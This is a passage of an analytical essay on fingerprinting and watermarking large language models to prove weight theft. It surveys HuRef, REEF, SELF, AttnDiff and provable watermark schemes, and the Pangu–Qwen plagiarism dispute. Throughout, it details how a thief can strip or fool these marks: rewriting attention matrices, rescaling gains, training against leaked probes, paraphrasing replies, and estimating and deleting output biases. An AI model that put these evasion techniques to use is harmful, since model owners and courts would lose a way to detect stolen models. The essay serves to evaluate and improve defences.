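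People also don't search for flaws at random. Anderson thinks hostile testers find far more of them than evaluators paid by the vendor. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that carried Star Trek in the early 1990s, students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, so they worked hard to break the encryption. A company's own engineers may not look as hard for flaws that would embarrass their colleagues.

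Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model people who search for flaws either to report them or to exploit them, and assume that exploiting a flaw usually pays better. Suppose a flaw is worth 100 to an attacker and 20 to someone who would report it, and that a closed system costs 15 to examine while an open one costs nothing. Each searcher can either compete with an equally skilled rival over the open system, winning half the prize on average, or search the closed one alone. The attacker chooses the closed system, expecting 85 instead of 50, while the other searcher chooses the open one, expecting 10 instead of 5. Park and Park prove that with enough searchers, attackers are more likely to be the first to find flaws in closed systems than in open ones.

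This is a good reason to want outside scrutiny before a release, but a weaker one afterwards, because success in their model means that a good searcher finds a flaw first and gets it fixed, and a released fingerprint can't be fixed. The result also requires many searchers and a closed system that is worth a bad searcher's effort. An owner could also make the search easier for good searchers alone by paying outside experts to attack the method under a confidentiality agreement, though each expert is one more person who might leak it.

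### Pavlovic's case for hiding the defender's type

The usual view in security is that attackers have the easier job because they need only one way in. Anderson gives an extreme example in which a system has a million bugs, each of which turns up once in a billion hours. An attacker will find one of them in about a thousand hours, but a defender who has already searched for a million hours has only about one chance in a thousand of having removed that bug.

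Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, argues that the advantage shifts from the attacker to the defender once the attacker is inside. The defender then needs to recognise only one marker, while the attacker has to hide them all. A model thief is in this position, because the thief already has the model and the owner needs only one identifying trait to remain.

Pavlovic describes this in terms of game theory. In poker, a player's cards are their secrets, and their habits and appetite for risk are their type. In games of imperfect information, players know each other's types but not each other's secrets. In games of incomplete information, they know neither. If the key is the secret and the lock is the type, a defender who follows Kerckhoffs's rule exposes their type. Pavlovic thinks security is a game of incomplete information, in which defenders can improve their odds by studying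 the attacker's type and hiding their own.

He supports this with a toy game between two armies whose borders have the same fixed length. Each army can see any point on a straight line between two places it holds. A defender who pulls back into a compact circle is besieged, and the attacker can see its every move. A defender who gives up some ground draws the attacker into view and wins in the long run if it started with enough territory. Pavlovic calls the model very crude, and it assumes that the attacker keeps advancing into the ground the defender gives up. The game also supports watching the attacker more than it supports hiding the defence.

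The point about markers is more useful to a fingerprint owner. Suppose the owner uses five unrelated fingerprints and a thief has an 80% chance of removing any one of them. If the removals are independent, the thief has only a 33% chance of removing all five. A thief who knows about all five can practice removing each one, but without knowing how many there are, the thief can't tell whether any remain. Using more fingerprints also increases false alarms. If each test wrongly flags an innocent model once in 22,000 checks, the five together will do so about once in 4,400.

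The calculation depends on the assumption of independence, but a thief can apply every known removal technique at once. They can fine-tune the model, prune it, merge it with a related model and filter its replies, all without knowing which fingerprints it contains. If one round of fine-tuning erases all five marks, the owner in effect had only one. The owner's best answer is that each technique lowers the model's quality somewhat, and the thief can't tell which techniques were unnecessary. Measuring how much quality is lost this way requires experiments that compare informed and uninformed attackers.

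Pavlovic concedes that it is usually much easier to work out how a lock works than to find the right key. His example is the DVD. Each encrypted disc had to carry its own key to be playable, so a copier only needed to learn where to look. A planted fingerprint has a similar problem, since the stolen weights contain the planted answers. When the old protection stopped working, film companies could add new obstacles to later discs or take people to court, but the owner of a stolen model can only go to court.

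He also hopes for systems on which an attack is very hard to devise, though easy to carry out once devised. That hope looks weaker now that, as Park and Park note, AI tools have made the search for vulnerabilities much faster and opened it to many more people.

### What secrecy costs the owner

The more insiders know the method, the more likely it is to leak. Suppose twenty people know it and each has a 2% chance per year of revealing it, deliberately or by accident. The chance of at least one leak within three years is then 70%, compared with 26% if only five people know. Barry Fitzgerald, answering Swire on the same mailing list, went further, arguing that every secret gets out eventually if enough people are interested in it.

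For an owner who uses secrecy only as an extra layer, a leak should not be a disaster. But the comparison also has to include what the owner gives up. Say that an informed thief escapes detection 40% of the time and an uninformed one 10% of the time. With a 70% chance that the method has leaked, a thief escapes

0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31%

of the time. That is better than the 40% the owner would face by publishing the same design. But if outside criticism before release would have produced a design that an informed thief can evade only 20% of the time, publishing would have been the better choice. These numbers are made up, but the comparison is the one an owner has to make.

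A more serious problem is that the owner gets no feedback either. When a suspect service produces none of the planted answers, its host may be innocent or may have removed the fingerprint. If thieves can reliably remove the fingerprint, every check comes back negative, just as it would if nobody had stolen the model. A researcher would probably have published the attack if the method were public, but a company that keeps its method secret can go on planting a useless fingerprint in one model after another.

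Companies also have reasons for secrecy that are unrelated to security. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* describes a later article in which Swire distinguishes between hiding a system because disclosure would help attackers and hiding it because disclosure would help competitors. Outsiders can't easily tell which motive applies. Anderson found that vendors of security products often preferred to say nothing about bugs until publicity forced them to act. He and his colleagues once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the company spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame.

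### Which deployments suit secrecy

Swire argues that secrecy works best in organisations, such as militaries, that know who their defenders are and can order them to act. Disclosure works better when many third parties need the information and there is no way to inform only the friendly ones. An AI company that gives a model to six hosting partners and wants to know which of them leaked it is in a similar position to a military. A few employees do all the checking, and the company can act on the result by ending a contract, without having to explain the test to a judge. It gains little by publishing the method, provided that someone competent has tried hard to break it.

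The method is harder to keep secret when anyone can download the weights. Thousands of people can experiment on them for years, and several may work out the method and tell the others. Websites that screen uploads and experts in a court case would also need the test.

An owner can plant both a public and a private fingerprint. The owner would then use the private one only to decide which services to investigate, and rely on the public one as evidence. This arrangement is weak against a thief who removes the public fingerprint but misses the private one. The owner would know about the theft but could prove it only by revealing the private method, and every other thief could then practice defeating it.

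## The case for fingerprints that rest on no secret

An owner no longer has to choose between proving a theft and protecting the method if nothing about the fingerprint is secret. Several research groups therefore look for traits that models acquire in ordinary training, and publish the exact recipe for measuring them. Anyone who has two sets of weights can then test whether one model descends from the other. (An owner could also plant a mark with a private key and publish a second key for detecting it, but the private key would still need protection.)

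A test that relies on no secret has nothing to leak. The owner can repeat it as often as a court or a sceptical journalist asks, and an expert for the accused can repeat it too. Each public demonstration of a planted fingerprint, by contrast, uses up some of its secret questions.

Flaws also do less lasting damage to fingerprints based on natural traits than to planted ones. If someone finds a flaw in how a trait is measured, researchers can correct the measurement and apply it to a copy stolen years earlier.

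Without a secret key, a fingerprint is secure only if a thief who has read the method can't alter the trait it relies on and still have a good model.

### Rewriting weights without changing the model

*HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) first puts all of each model's weights into a single list and computes the cosine similarity between two models' lists. This is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Ten models built from Meta's LLaMA-7B all scored above 0.995 against it. Four separately trained models of the same size, including Meta's LLaMA-2, scored below 0.02.

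Zeng and colleagues then trained a copy of LLaMA-7B with an added penalty for resembling the original. As the similarity fell, the copy's benchmark scores dropped quickly to the level of random guessing.

But a thief can change the list without any training, because many different sets of weights compute exactly the same thing. The clearest case is attention, the step in which a language model decides how much each token should draw on each of the others. The model represents a token as a row of numbers, h. One weight matrix, W_Q, turns this row into a "query", and another, W_K, turns it into a "key" (nothing to do with secret keys). The score that token i gives to token j is

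(hᵢW_Q)(hⱼW_K)^T = hᵢ(W_Q W_K^T)hⱼ^T,

where T means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. Only the product W_Q W_K^T affects the score. A thief can therefore pick any invertible matrix C, replace W_Q by W_Q C, and replace W_K by W_K C^(-T), where C^(-T) is the inverse of C with rows and columns swapped. The two changes cancel:

(W_Q C)(W_K C^(-T))^T = W_Q C C^(-1) W_K^T = W_Q W_K^T.

For example, using two-by-two matrices, each written as its two rows, the thief picks C = (0, 2), (−1, 0), which makes C^(-T) = (0, 0.5), (−1, 0).

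| | Original model | Rewritten model |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q | (1, 2), (2, −1) | (−2, 2), (1, 4) |
| W_K | (4, 1), (2, −2) | (−1, 2), (2, 1) |
| W_Q W_K^T | (6, −2), (7, 6) | (6, −2), (7, 6) |

Multiplying the matching entries of the two versions of W_Q and adding the results gives 1 × (−2) + 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 + (−1) × 4 = 0, so their cosine similarity is zero, as if the models were unrelated. It is also zero for W_K. A measurement on either matrix alone therefore can't detect the copy, but any measurement on the product still can. Many models, including Llama, also rotate queries and keys according to each token's position. This restricts the choice of C, but infinitely many choices remain.

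Zeng and colleagues identified two more ways to rewrite a model, both of which reorder its internal units. They built three products of weight matrices in which all these changes cancel. On the same models, the products gave similarities of at least 0.91 for the ten derivatives and at most 0.03 for the other four.

### Measurements that depend on a choice of text

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares two models by feeding both the same 200 text samples and recording the row of numbers each model produces for each sample at a chosen layer. For each model, it then makes a 200-by-200 table showing how similar the rows are for every pair of samples. The score is the cosine similarity between the two tables after subtracting averages, a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Shuffling a model's internal units doesn't change its table, and the two models can be different sizes.

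At the 18th layer, models derived from Llama-2-7B scored 0.997 against it on average, and unrelated models scored 0.222. One derivative, Llemma, still scored 0.996 after further training on 700 billion tokens, while HuRef's products gave it only 0.226.

The choice of samples greatly affects the score. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, reran REEF on seven models unrelated to Llama2-7B. The models scored between 0.19 and 0.24 on TruthfulQA, the question set used in the original tests, but between 0.59 and 0.68 on SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews. A dishonest accuser could try several data sets and present the most damaging one.

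HuRef has a similar weakness, because its matrix products include the model's representations of a chosen set of tokens. SELF reports an automated search for tokens that would make Qwen1.5-7B look like a copy of Llama2-7B. After 100 rounds, the search had raised the similarity from 28% to 95% without changing either model.

Zeng and colleagues specify using the rarest tokens in a standard body of text. If a judge insisted on that rule, the accuser would have few choices of tokens to search through. So a method is fully public only if it also fixes the inputs and the threshold.

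### SELF

SELF uses no input text. It computes the product W_Q W_K^T for each of a model's first eight layers and records the 256 largest singular values, which measure how far a matrix stretches space in different directions. The product in the two-by-two example has singular values of 10 and 5 before and after the rewriting.

SELF also records the 256 largest eigenvalues of W_Q^T W_K. Eigenvalues are another set of numbers that characterise a square matrix. In the example, this matrix changes from (8, −3), (6, 4) to (4, −3), (6, 8), but its eigenvalues stay the same. SELF rescales each list to a standard length and measures the distance between two models as the sum of the absolute differences between their lists.

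Hanxiu Zhang and colleagues treat any model at a distance below 24 as a derivative. Unrelated models were all at least 34.5 away from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama2-7B. Most derivatives were much closer than 24, but a version of Qwen2.5 with heavy further training on code reached 21.0, and a Llama cut down to 1.3 billion parameters reached 23.3.

They also used LeafBench, a benchmark of 65 models from seven families:

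| | Accuracy | Derivatives found at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| SELF | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| HuRef | 98.3% | 88.8% |
| REEF | 89.4% | 62.7% |

SELF's accuracy is slightly inflated, since the researchers chose a threshold of 24 partly because it worked best on this benchmark. The exact value hardly matters, though, as accuracy stayed above 99% for thresholds from 22 to 26. A false alarm rate of 1% is a bigger concern for a website that screens uploads, because it would mean flagging about 100 of every 10,000 unrelated models.

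SELF can detect only inherited weights. The developers of FuseLLM-7B started from the weights of Llama2-7B and trained the model to imitate the outputs of two others. SELF measured a distance of 0.4 between FuseLLM-7B and Llama2-7B, but 44.6 and 56.5 for the other two, well inside the range for unrelated models. SELF would therefore miss a model that a thief trained from scratch on a stolen model's outputs.

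### AttnDiff

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNDIFF*, measure how a model shifts its attention when one word reverses the meaning of a sentence. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write 60 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect".
2. Run both sentences of each pair through the model, and record how much attention each token pays to each other token. A model has many attention units, called heads, in every layer, and each head gives its own table.
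3. Subtract one sentence's table from the other's, and keep the three largest singular values of the difference.
4. Do the same for the second model, and compare the two sets of results with CKA, as in REEF.

Rewriting W_Q and W_K doesn't change the attention scores, so it can't change this measurement either. Subtracting the tables removes much of what a model does with any sentence on a given subject. This step raised Llemma's score against Llama-2-7B from 0.29 to 0.99.

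Haobo Zhang and colleagues summarise AttnDiff's results as scores above 0.98 for derivatives and below 0.22 for unrelated models. Their larger test, on 36 derivatives and 33 unrelated models, separated the two groups less clearly. At a threshold of 0.25, AttnDiff found all 36 derivatives but also flagged eight unrelated models, a precision of 82%. At 0.90, it flagged no unrelated models but missed eight derivatives. Given a random derivative and a random unrelated model, AttnDiff scores the derivative higher 98.8% of the time, compared with 98.7% for REEF.

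Ordinary derivatives are no longer a hard test for methods of this kind. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its own weight-based measurement and an adapted version of HuRef both classified all 29 pairs of models correctly. That is too few pairs to establish a low rate of false accusation. The paper lists hostile fine-tuning, merging and chance resemblances in large collections of models as problems that need further study.

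### Hosts that keep their weights private

The most obvious objection is that a thief who sells answers over the internet will not hand over the model's weights. Jie Zhang and colleagues accept this as a limit of REEF, which they designed for open models.

SELF replies that its test belongs to a later stage of a dispute, when the owner has already become suspicious by querying the service and a neutral expert gets temporary access to both models. This partly answers the worry that a dishonest claimant could use a lawsuit to steal a rival's model, because the expert would report only a distance and the claimant would never see the weights. But the owner still needs evidence from queries to persuade a court to order the inspection. That evidence has to come from either a planted fingerprint or a natural one that works through queries, such as TOPF.

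Under this division of labour, an owner who has only a private fingerprint could use it to justify an inspection, then rely on a public test of the weights to prove the theft rather than revealing the private method. The court may still ask what the suspicion is based on, but it could hear that evidence in closed session.

Zeng and colleagues suggest a way to avoid inspection altogether. Each company would feed HuRef's products into an image generator, so that related models produce similar pictures. The generator they used was trained on photographs of dogs, so its pictures are of dogs. The company would publish its picture with a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that the picture came from weights the company had publicly committed to, without revealing those weights. A dishonest company could still commit to an innocent model and serve a stolen one, so each company would also have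 to prove that its model's answers came from the committed weights. A thief has no reason to volunteer, so the scheme would have to be compulsory.

AttnDiff also tests a version that needs only the probability of every possible next token. It gave 0.82 for one derivative and 0.58 for one unrelated model. Two models are too few to set a threshold, and a service that returns only text doesn't provide these probabilities.

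These difficulties don't arise when the suspect publishes its weights, as the makers of Llama3-V did.

### Attackers who know the measurement

A thief can also learn from a public method exactly what to change. The easiest attack would be to rewrite the weights in a way the method's designers overlooked. Zeng and colleagues say their list covers every rewriting that preserves both the model's design and its output, but they left the normalisation step out of their equations.

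That component allows another rewriting. Before the attention step, most models multiply each number in a token's row by a learned factor called a gain. A thief can halve the first gain and double the first row of W_Q, W_K and the third matrix that reads the same input. The model's output stays exactly the same, but the product in the two-by-two example changes to (24, −4), (14, 6), and its singular values go from 10 and 5 to about 27.8 and 7.2. SELF uses only their ratio, which changes from 2:1 to nearly 4:1. A real model has thousands of gains in every layer, so a thief could probably raise the distance above 24 without making the model any worse.

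Multiplying the gains back into the weights before measuring is an easy repair. It also works on copies that thieves have already rewritten, since the owner never had to plant anything in them. AttnDiff doesn't need the repair, because the rewriting leaves the attention scores unchanged.

Training against the measurement is harder to rule out. All four groups tested this attack and concluded that their methods withstood it, but their attacks were fairly weak.

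The REEF researchers fine-tuned a small model, OPT-1.3B, to look different from the original. The similarity didn't fall when they combined this goal with an ordinary task, and when they trained for this goal alone, the model answered everything with "and and and". However, their training objective measured the similarity of final outputs, while REEF measures it at an internal layer. An attacker who has read the paper would train against that layer directly.

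For SELF, the attacker knew the whole procedure and trained Llama2-7B to increase its distance from the original. The model became unusable while the distance was still below 17. A second attack tried to make the model look like Qwen2.5-7B. The model ended up at a distance of 52.7 from Qwen and only 6.1 from Llama, and lost most of its ability to predict text.

The first attack minimised 1/distance, an awkward objective because it pushes extremely hard when the distance is close to zero and hardly at all once it has grown. The push is a million times weaker at a distance of 10 than at 0.01. The early steps may therefore have wrecked the model while the later ones did little to disguise it. An attacker who aimed for a distance of 30 with a steady push might do better.

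### AttnDiff against an attacker who holds some of the probes

AttnDiff tests an attacker who knows the procedure and has obtained some of the sentence pairs used as probes. The attacker starts with a Japanese-language derivative of Google's Gemma-2-2B that had a similarity of 0.992 to the original. For 96 steps, the attacker trains it to shrink the shifts in attention on the leaked pairs, while also training it on ordinary text. AttnDiff then reports the model's similarity to the original on the leaked pairs, on the other pairs from the same set of 60, and on 60 new pairs.

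| Pairs leaked | Score on leaked pairs | Score on the rest of the set | Score on fresh pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 60 | 0.738 | 0.967 | 0.991 |
| 24 of 60 | 0.964 | 0.935 | 0.990 |
| 36 of 60 | 0.934 | 0.964 | 0.988 |
| 48 of 60 | 0.917 | 0.987 | 0.988 |

The attack had some effect on the pairs the attacker knew and almost none on fresh ones. It looks strongest with only 12 leaked pairs because the number of training steps was fixed, so the attacker used each pair eight times, compared with twice when 48 pairs were leaked. An attacker with more time could train on all 48 for longer.

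The model also stayed usable. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was between 22.0 and 23.7 after the attack. The same training without the attack brought it down to about 19.8, so the disguise made the model's predictions worse, but a thief might accept the difference.

Haobo Zhang and colleagues say that the experiment used one pair of models and a small training budget, and that the attacker didn't train directly against the final score. They recommend keeping some probes private and replacing any that leak.

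Following that advice means adding a key to a method that was supposed to need no secret. This key is much better than a list of planted questions because the owner can change it after the theft. The trait is already in the stolen copy, and the owner can measure it with any new set of sentence pairs. Kerckhoffs wanted keys to be changeable, and planted fingerprints no longer are once the model is released.

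The probes would not need to stay secret for long. A judge could have an expert write 60 new pairs after both sides had handed over their weights, so the thief could not have trained against them and the accuser could not have chosen them to support the accusation.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

Huawei published the weights of its Pangu Pro MoE model on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. On 4 July an outsider using the name HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub that used an open method to accuse Huawei of copying. The paper claimed an "extraordinary correlation" between Huawei's model and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025).

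Few people knew who had made the claim. In TMTPost, zhangxinyue (2025) described an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) cites the paper under six names, beginning with Do-hyeon Yoon. If the method had been secret, readers would have had little reason to believe an accusation from such a source. But anyone could download both models and repeat the calculation, so the accuser's identity mattered less.

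The method calculates the standard deviation of the numbers in each attention matrix, a measure of how spread out they are, and tracks how it changes from layer to layer. The idea, as Xu and colleagues describe it, is that this pattern stays stable as training continues. HonestAGI found a correlation of 0.927 between the patterns of Pangu and Qwen, even though Pangu has 72 billion parameters and Qwen has 14 billion.

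Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. It said that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and that the lab had referred to other open-source code in line with the usual standards. The statement described how Huawei had built the model but didn't address the correlation. The paper later disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found that the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine still had a copy, so others could still check it.

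A correlation of 0.927 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose the spread in five successive layers is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in one model and 2, 3, 5, 4 and 7 in another. The correlation is 0.90 because both series tend to rise. If unrelated models often follow a similar trend from their first layer to their last, many pairs will score above 0.9. Huawei or anyone else could test this by running the same calculation on a few dozen models with known histories.

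The measurement also can't reliably clear a suspect. It is computed on each matrix separately, so a thief can change the result by rewriting the weights. In the two-by-two example, the standard deviation of W_Q rises from 1.2 to 2.2 while the model's output stays the same. A low correlation would therefore not have proved Huawei innocent, just as a high one does not prove it guilty. SELF, which came out five months later, suits the question better because it measures the product of the two matrices. Anyone can run it on Pangu and Qwen, since both companies have published the weights.

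## The case that no fingerprint survives full access to the weights

Sceptics think the argument over public and secret methods matters little once a thief has the weights, because the thief can change any of them as long as the model stays useful. Fingerprints must fail if the thief can always find a good model without the mark, but one can survive if such models are too hard to find. Researchers have published proofs of both results, which don't contradict each other because they start from different assumptions about what the thief knows.

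### Marks that leave behaviour unchanged

The easiest marks to remove are those that don't affect what the model does. An owner could, for example, hide a message in the order of a layer's internal units, since reordering them doesn't change the output. A layer of 4,096 units has enough possible orders to hold more than 43,000 bits. But the thief can shuffle the units at random, which destroys the message even if the owner encoded it with a secret key.

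In 2001 a group of cryptographers extended this reasoning to every mark that leaves a program's behaviour exactly unchanged. Their argument relies on an indistinguishability obfuscator, a tool that scrambles a program's code without changing what the program does. If two programs of the same length always give the same outputs, no efficient test can tell their scrambled versions apart. The argument has four steps:

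1. The thief runs the marked program through the obfuscator. This takes neither the key nor the original program.
2. Imagine that someone also scrambles the original, after padding it with idle instructions to the same length. The original and the marked program behave identically, so no efficient test can tell the two scrambled versions apart.
3. The owner's detector, with the secret key inside it, is an efficient test. It must therefore give the same verdict on both versions almost every time.
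4. The scrambled original has no mark, and a usable detector almost never finds marks in unmarked programs. So it almost never finds one in the thief's version either.

The argument needs an obfuscator, and cryptographers have designed candidates that rest on well-studied assumptions. None is practical for a large model. In *OML*, a proposal for controlling models that anyone can download, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) write that obfuscation has "severe scalability and performance issues". But simpler rewriting, like the shuffle above, already removes many marks of this kind.

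The argument also requires the marked program to behave exactly like the original, and a program with a memorised fingerprint does not. The toy model answers "rhubarb" where the original would answer "ivy", so step 2 fails. An obfuscator would preserve the "rhubarb" answer, and could even help the owner by making it harder for a thief who reads the code to find the question that triggers it.

Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues used this loophole in *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities*. They proved that, if such obfuscators exist, an owner can mark certain cryptographic programs so that no efficient attacker can remove the mark while keeping the program working. The proof requires allowing the marked program to give a wrong output on a negligible share of inputs.

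Their result doesn't carry over to language models, because it concerns programs that nobody can learn from examples. One kind, a pseudorandom function, gives outputs that look random to anyone without its key. A language model's answers, by contrast, are good training material, so a thief can use the stolen model's answers to train a fresh one. If none of the thief's questions are about lighthouses, the new model gets no examples from which to learn "rhubarb".

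### Watermarks in the Sand

A later proof covers marks that do change behaviour, though it concerns content and not models. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, consider an attacker who has a watermarked answer, such as an essay, and wants an equally good one without the watermark. The new essay doesn't have to say the same thing, as long as it would get the same grade. The attacker has two tools:

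- A quality oracle scores any answer to a given prompt.
- A perturbation oracle makes a small random change to an answer, such as replacing a few words. The change must have a reasonable chance of not lowering the quality, and a long series of such changes must be able to reach every other good answer.

The attacker changes the essay slightly, keeps the new version if it scores at least as well, and repeats. This produces a random walk through the set of good essays. After enough steps, the final essay depends on the two tools but hardly at all on the original essay.

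The attacker doesn't need the key because neither tool depends on it. Suppose the detector wrongly flags at most 1% of essays written without knowledge of the key. The essay at the end of a long walk is effectively written without that knowledge, so it has about a 99% chance of passing as unmarked. The owner can't prevent this by counting more of the good essays as marked, since that would raise the rate of false accusations.

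In their simplest theorem, Hanlin Zhang and colleagues guarantee only about half that success rate. The theorem assumes the walk works well among answers of at least median quality, but half of all watermarked answers start below the median. If the walk also works among weaker answers, the success rate approaches 99%. The number of changes needed grows with the time it takes for the walk's position to become nearly independent of its starting point.

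The attack was tested on 200-token news texts that Llama2-7B generated under three watermarking schemes. A small model, T5-XL, rewrote short stretches of text, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored the results, with GPT-3.5 or a grammar checker catching small errors. The average detection scores fell from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 to 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7. A detector with a 5% false positive rate flags texts that score above about 1.64. GPT-4, as an independent judge, rated the originals only slightly better, with averages between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, but those averages cover only the texts on which the attack succeeded.

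The assumption that other good answers can be reached sometimes fails. If a prompt asks for the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format, there is only one good answer. In that case, the model also can't vary its answer to carry a watermark without making it wrong or breaking the format.

### From essays to models

Hanlin Zhang and colleagues treat marks on a model's weights as a separate problem, but a host can still use their attack against fingerprints by applying it to the stolen model's replies, because a planted answer is a mark in a reply. A judge of quality would rate "ivy" at least as highly as the planted "rhubarb", so a few steps of the attack would probably replace it.

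Nasery, Contente and colleagues exclude rephrasing by assuming that the thief has no other model of equal quality, but Hanlin Zhang and colleagues succeeded in rephrasing text with T5, a much weaker model. When they used T5 to write the news texts by itself, GPT-4 picked the Llama version as better every time.

The main obstacle for the host is the amount of compute needed. If a walk takes 200 steps, and each step calls a helper model a twentieth the size of the stolen one, cleaning a reply would take about ten times as much compute as writing it. A host could reduce this by cleaning only short or odd replies, but would have to guess which replies those are.

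The walk could also run through models instead of replies. The thief would change the weights slightly, keep each change that didn't lower the benchmark scores, and continue until the model no longer depended on its starting point. The logic of the proof is the same for a fingerprint with a random key, but nobody knows how many steps such a walk would need with billions of weights. For comparison, if each step replaces six tokens of a 200-token text, about 140 steps will usually have touched every part of it.

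Ordinary further training also makes a long series of small changes to the weights, so its effect on fingerprints offers limited evidence. After such training, HuRef failed to detect Llemma's ancestry, but the REEF score barely changed.

The thief only has to walk far enough from the stolen weights to erase the fingerprint, which may take far fewer steps than erasing every trace of the starting point. Erasing every trace would amount to finding a good model from scratch, and nobody would need to steal a model if that were easy.

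### A mark that is provably hard to remove

Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, accept that a thief who knows enough can remove any mark, if only by training a new model. They ask what happens when the thief knows less, and define removal as a game played with a list of n numbers:

1. The owner draws a secret key.
2. The owner takes an original list and uses the key to turn it into a marked list.
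3. The thief sees the marked list and produces a new one.
4. The thief wins if the owner's detector finds no mark in the new list and the new list is close enough to the original.

The mark counts as unremovable if no efficient thief has more than a negligible chance of winning. The definition uses closeness to the original as a proxy for the model's quality.

In their scheme, the numbers are a language model's output biases. The model's last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the token's bias is a part of that score that stays the same in every context. The owner adds a random amount to each bias, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation ε. These added amounts are the key. With ε at 0.5, a typical addition multiplies or divides a token's odds by about 1.65. Christ and colleagues call the result a watermark, and it can identify text as well as models.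 It is also a fingerprint, because it is a mark in the weights that identifies copies of the model.

To check a suspect's weights, the owner subtracts the original biases from the suspect's, multiplies each difference by the key's number for that token, and adds up the results. The total is about ε²n for an intact copy and zero for the unmarked original. The owner therefore has to keep the original biases.

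The thief can lower this total only by moving the biases back towards their original values, but doesn't know which direction that is. With 50,000 possible directions, a random move barely lowers the total. Christ and colleagues prove that removing the mark requires a change of length on the order of εn/√(log n), while adding it requires only about ε√n. For n = 50,000, roughly the size of many vocabularies, and ignoring constant factors, the change needed to remove the mark is about 68 times as long as the one needed to add it with natural logarithms, or 57 times with base 2.

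A separate calculation includes the constants for one case, in which the detector's threshold is half the total for an intact copy. A thief who moves the biases 36 times as far as the owner did, in a random direction, has only about one chance in 1,000 of bringing the total below the threshold. If ε is 0.5, such a move changes a typical bias by 18, which multiplies or divides the token's odds by more than 60 million, so the model would produce nonsense.

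### Reading the mark from text

The owner can also check a suspect model using only its replies to queries. The added biases make some tokens slightly more common and others rarer, so the owner adds up the key's numbers for each distinct token in a reply. The positive and negative numbers roughly cancel in ordinary text, but their sum tends to be positive in text from a marked model.

Christ and colleagues tried this on two of Meta's 2022 OPT models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They generated stories, essays and code of up to 300 tokens, and counted only replies with at least 20 different tokens. With ε at 0.5 or more, the detector caught at least 80% of replies from the smaller model.

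They then simulated a thief's attack on the larger model by adding random noise to the marked biases. When the noise was as large as the mark, detection stayed above 80% for ε of at least 0.6. Noise twice as large as the mark reduced the quality score to zero at ε = 1, but the detector still detected the mark in at least half of the replies. The quality scores came from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which gave unmarked text about 60 out of 100.

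Random noise is a weak attack, though. It simulates a thief who changes the biases blindly, as in the theorem, rather than one who looks for a better direction.

The detection guarantee is also weak for short texts. The chance of missing a marked text is at most about e^(−ε⁴T), where T is the number of different tokens. With ε at 0.3, this bound is of little use until T reaches about 125, and most of the replies in the experiments had fewer than 100 different tokens. This matters less to a model owner than to a teacher with one essay, because the owner can collect replies until they contain enough different tokens. At 2,000, the bound is below one in ten million.

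### What the thief must not know

The two proofs differ most in whether the thief can measure quality. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues give the attacker a quality oracle, while the thief in the removal game has none. If the thief could measure the exact distance from any list of biases to the original, the thief would win quickly, because 50,001 distances would fix all 50,000 biases, just as three distances fix a point on a map. Real benchmarks are much less precise, but they would still be of some use to the thief.

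Christ and colleagues assume that, after seeing the marked biases, the thief's best guess about the originals is a bell curve centred on the marked ones, so the thief has no reason to think the originals were smaller, larger or more regular. This is a strong assumption for output biases, because Llama and OPT have none in their standard public code, which is the same as having biases of zero. A thief who knows this can delete the biases and recover the original model exactly. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply here because its assumption fails.

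A thief with only a rough idea of the original biases can also attack the mark effectively. Suppose the originals follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ. The thief's best guess at each original is then the marked bias multiplied by σ²/(σ² + ε²). Replacing the marked biases with these guesses weakens the mark and brings the biases closer to their original values.

| Spread of the original biases | Share of the mark left | Distance from the original, compared with the marked model |
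|---|---|---|
| None (all zero) | 0% | 0% |
| Half the size of the mark | 20% | 45% |
| Same size as the mark | 50% | 71% |
| Three times the mark | 90% | 95% |
| Ten times the mark | 99% | 99.5% |

Even a thief who knows nothing about the biases can estimate them from ordinary text. If the marked model predicts "harbour" 1.65 times as often as the word appears, the owner probably raised its bias by about 0.5. A token that appears 100 times gives an estimate accurate to about 0.1, and even a token with a frequency of one in ten million appears about that often in a billion tokens of text, which is little by the standards of model training. The method works less well on chat models, because the word frequencies they should have are harder to know.

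The owner's best response is to put the mark somewhere less predictable. The theorem about checking weights holds for any list of numbers, so the owner could add the random amounts to a large weight matrix whose original values vary ten times as much as the mark. Shrinking the matrix's values would then remove only 1% of the mark. But the simple check on text works only if the mark is in the biases. The owner would also have to undo any reordering or rewriting of the matrix before comparing it with the original.

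Distance is also an imperfect measure of quality. Adding the same amount to every bias leaves the model's output unchanged, because only the differences between tokens' scores matter. But the weight detector rejects any list of biases that is too far from the marked one, so with ε at 0.5 and 50,000 tokens, the thief can evade it by adding 60 to every bias. The owner can fix this by subtracting the average bias before checking the distance, and the text check doesn't have this problem.

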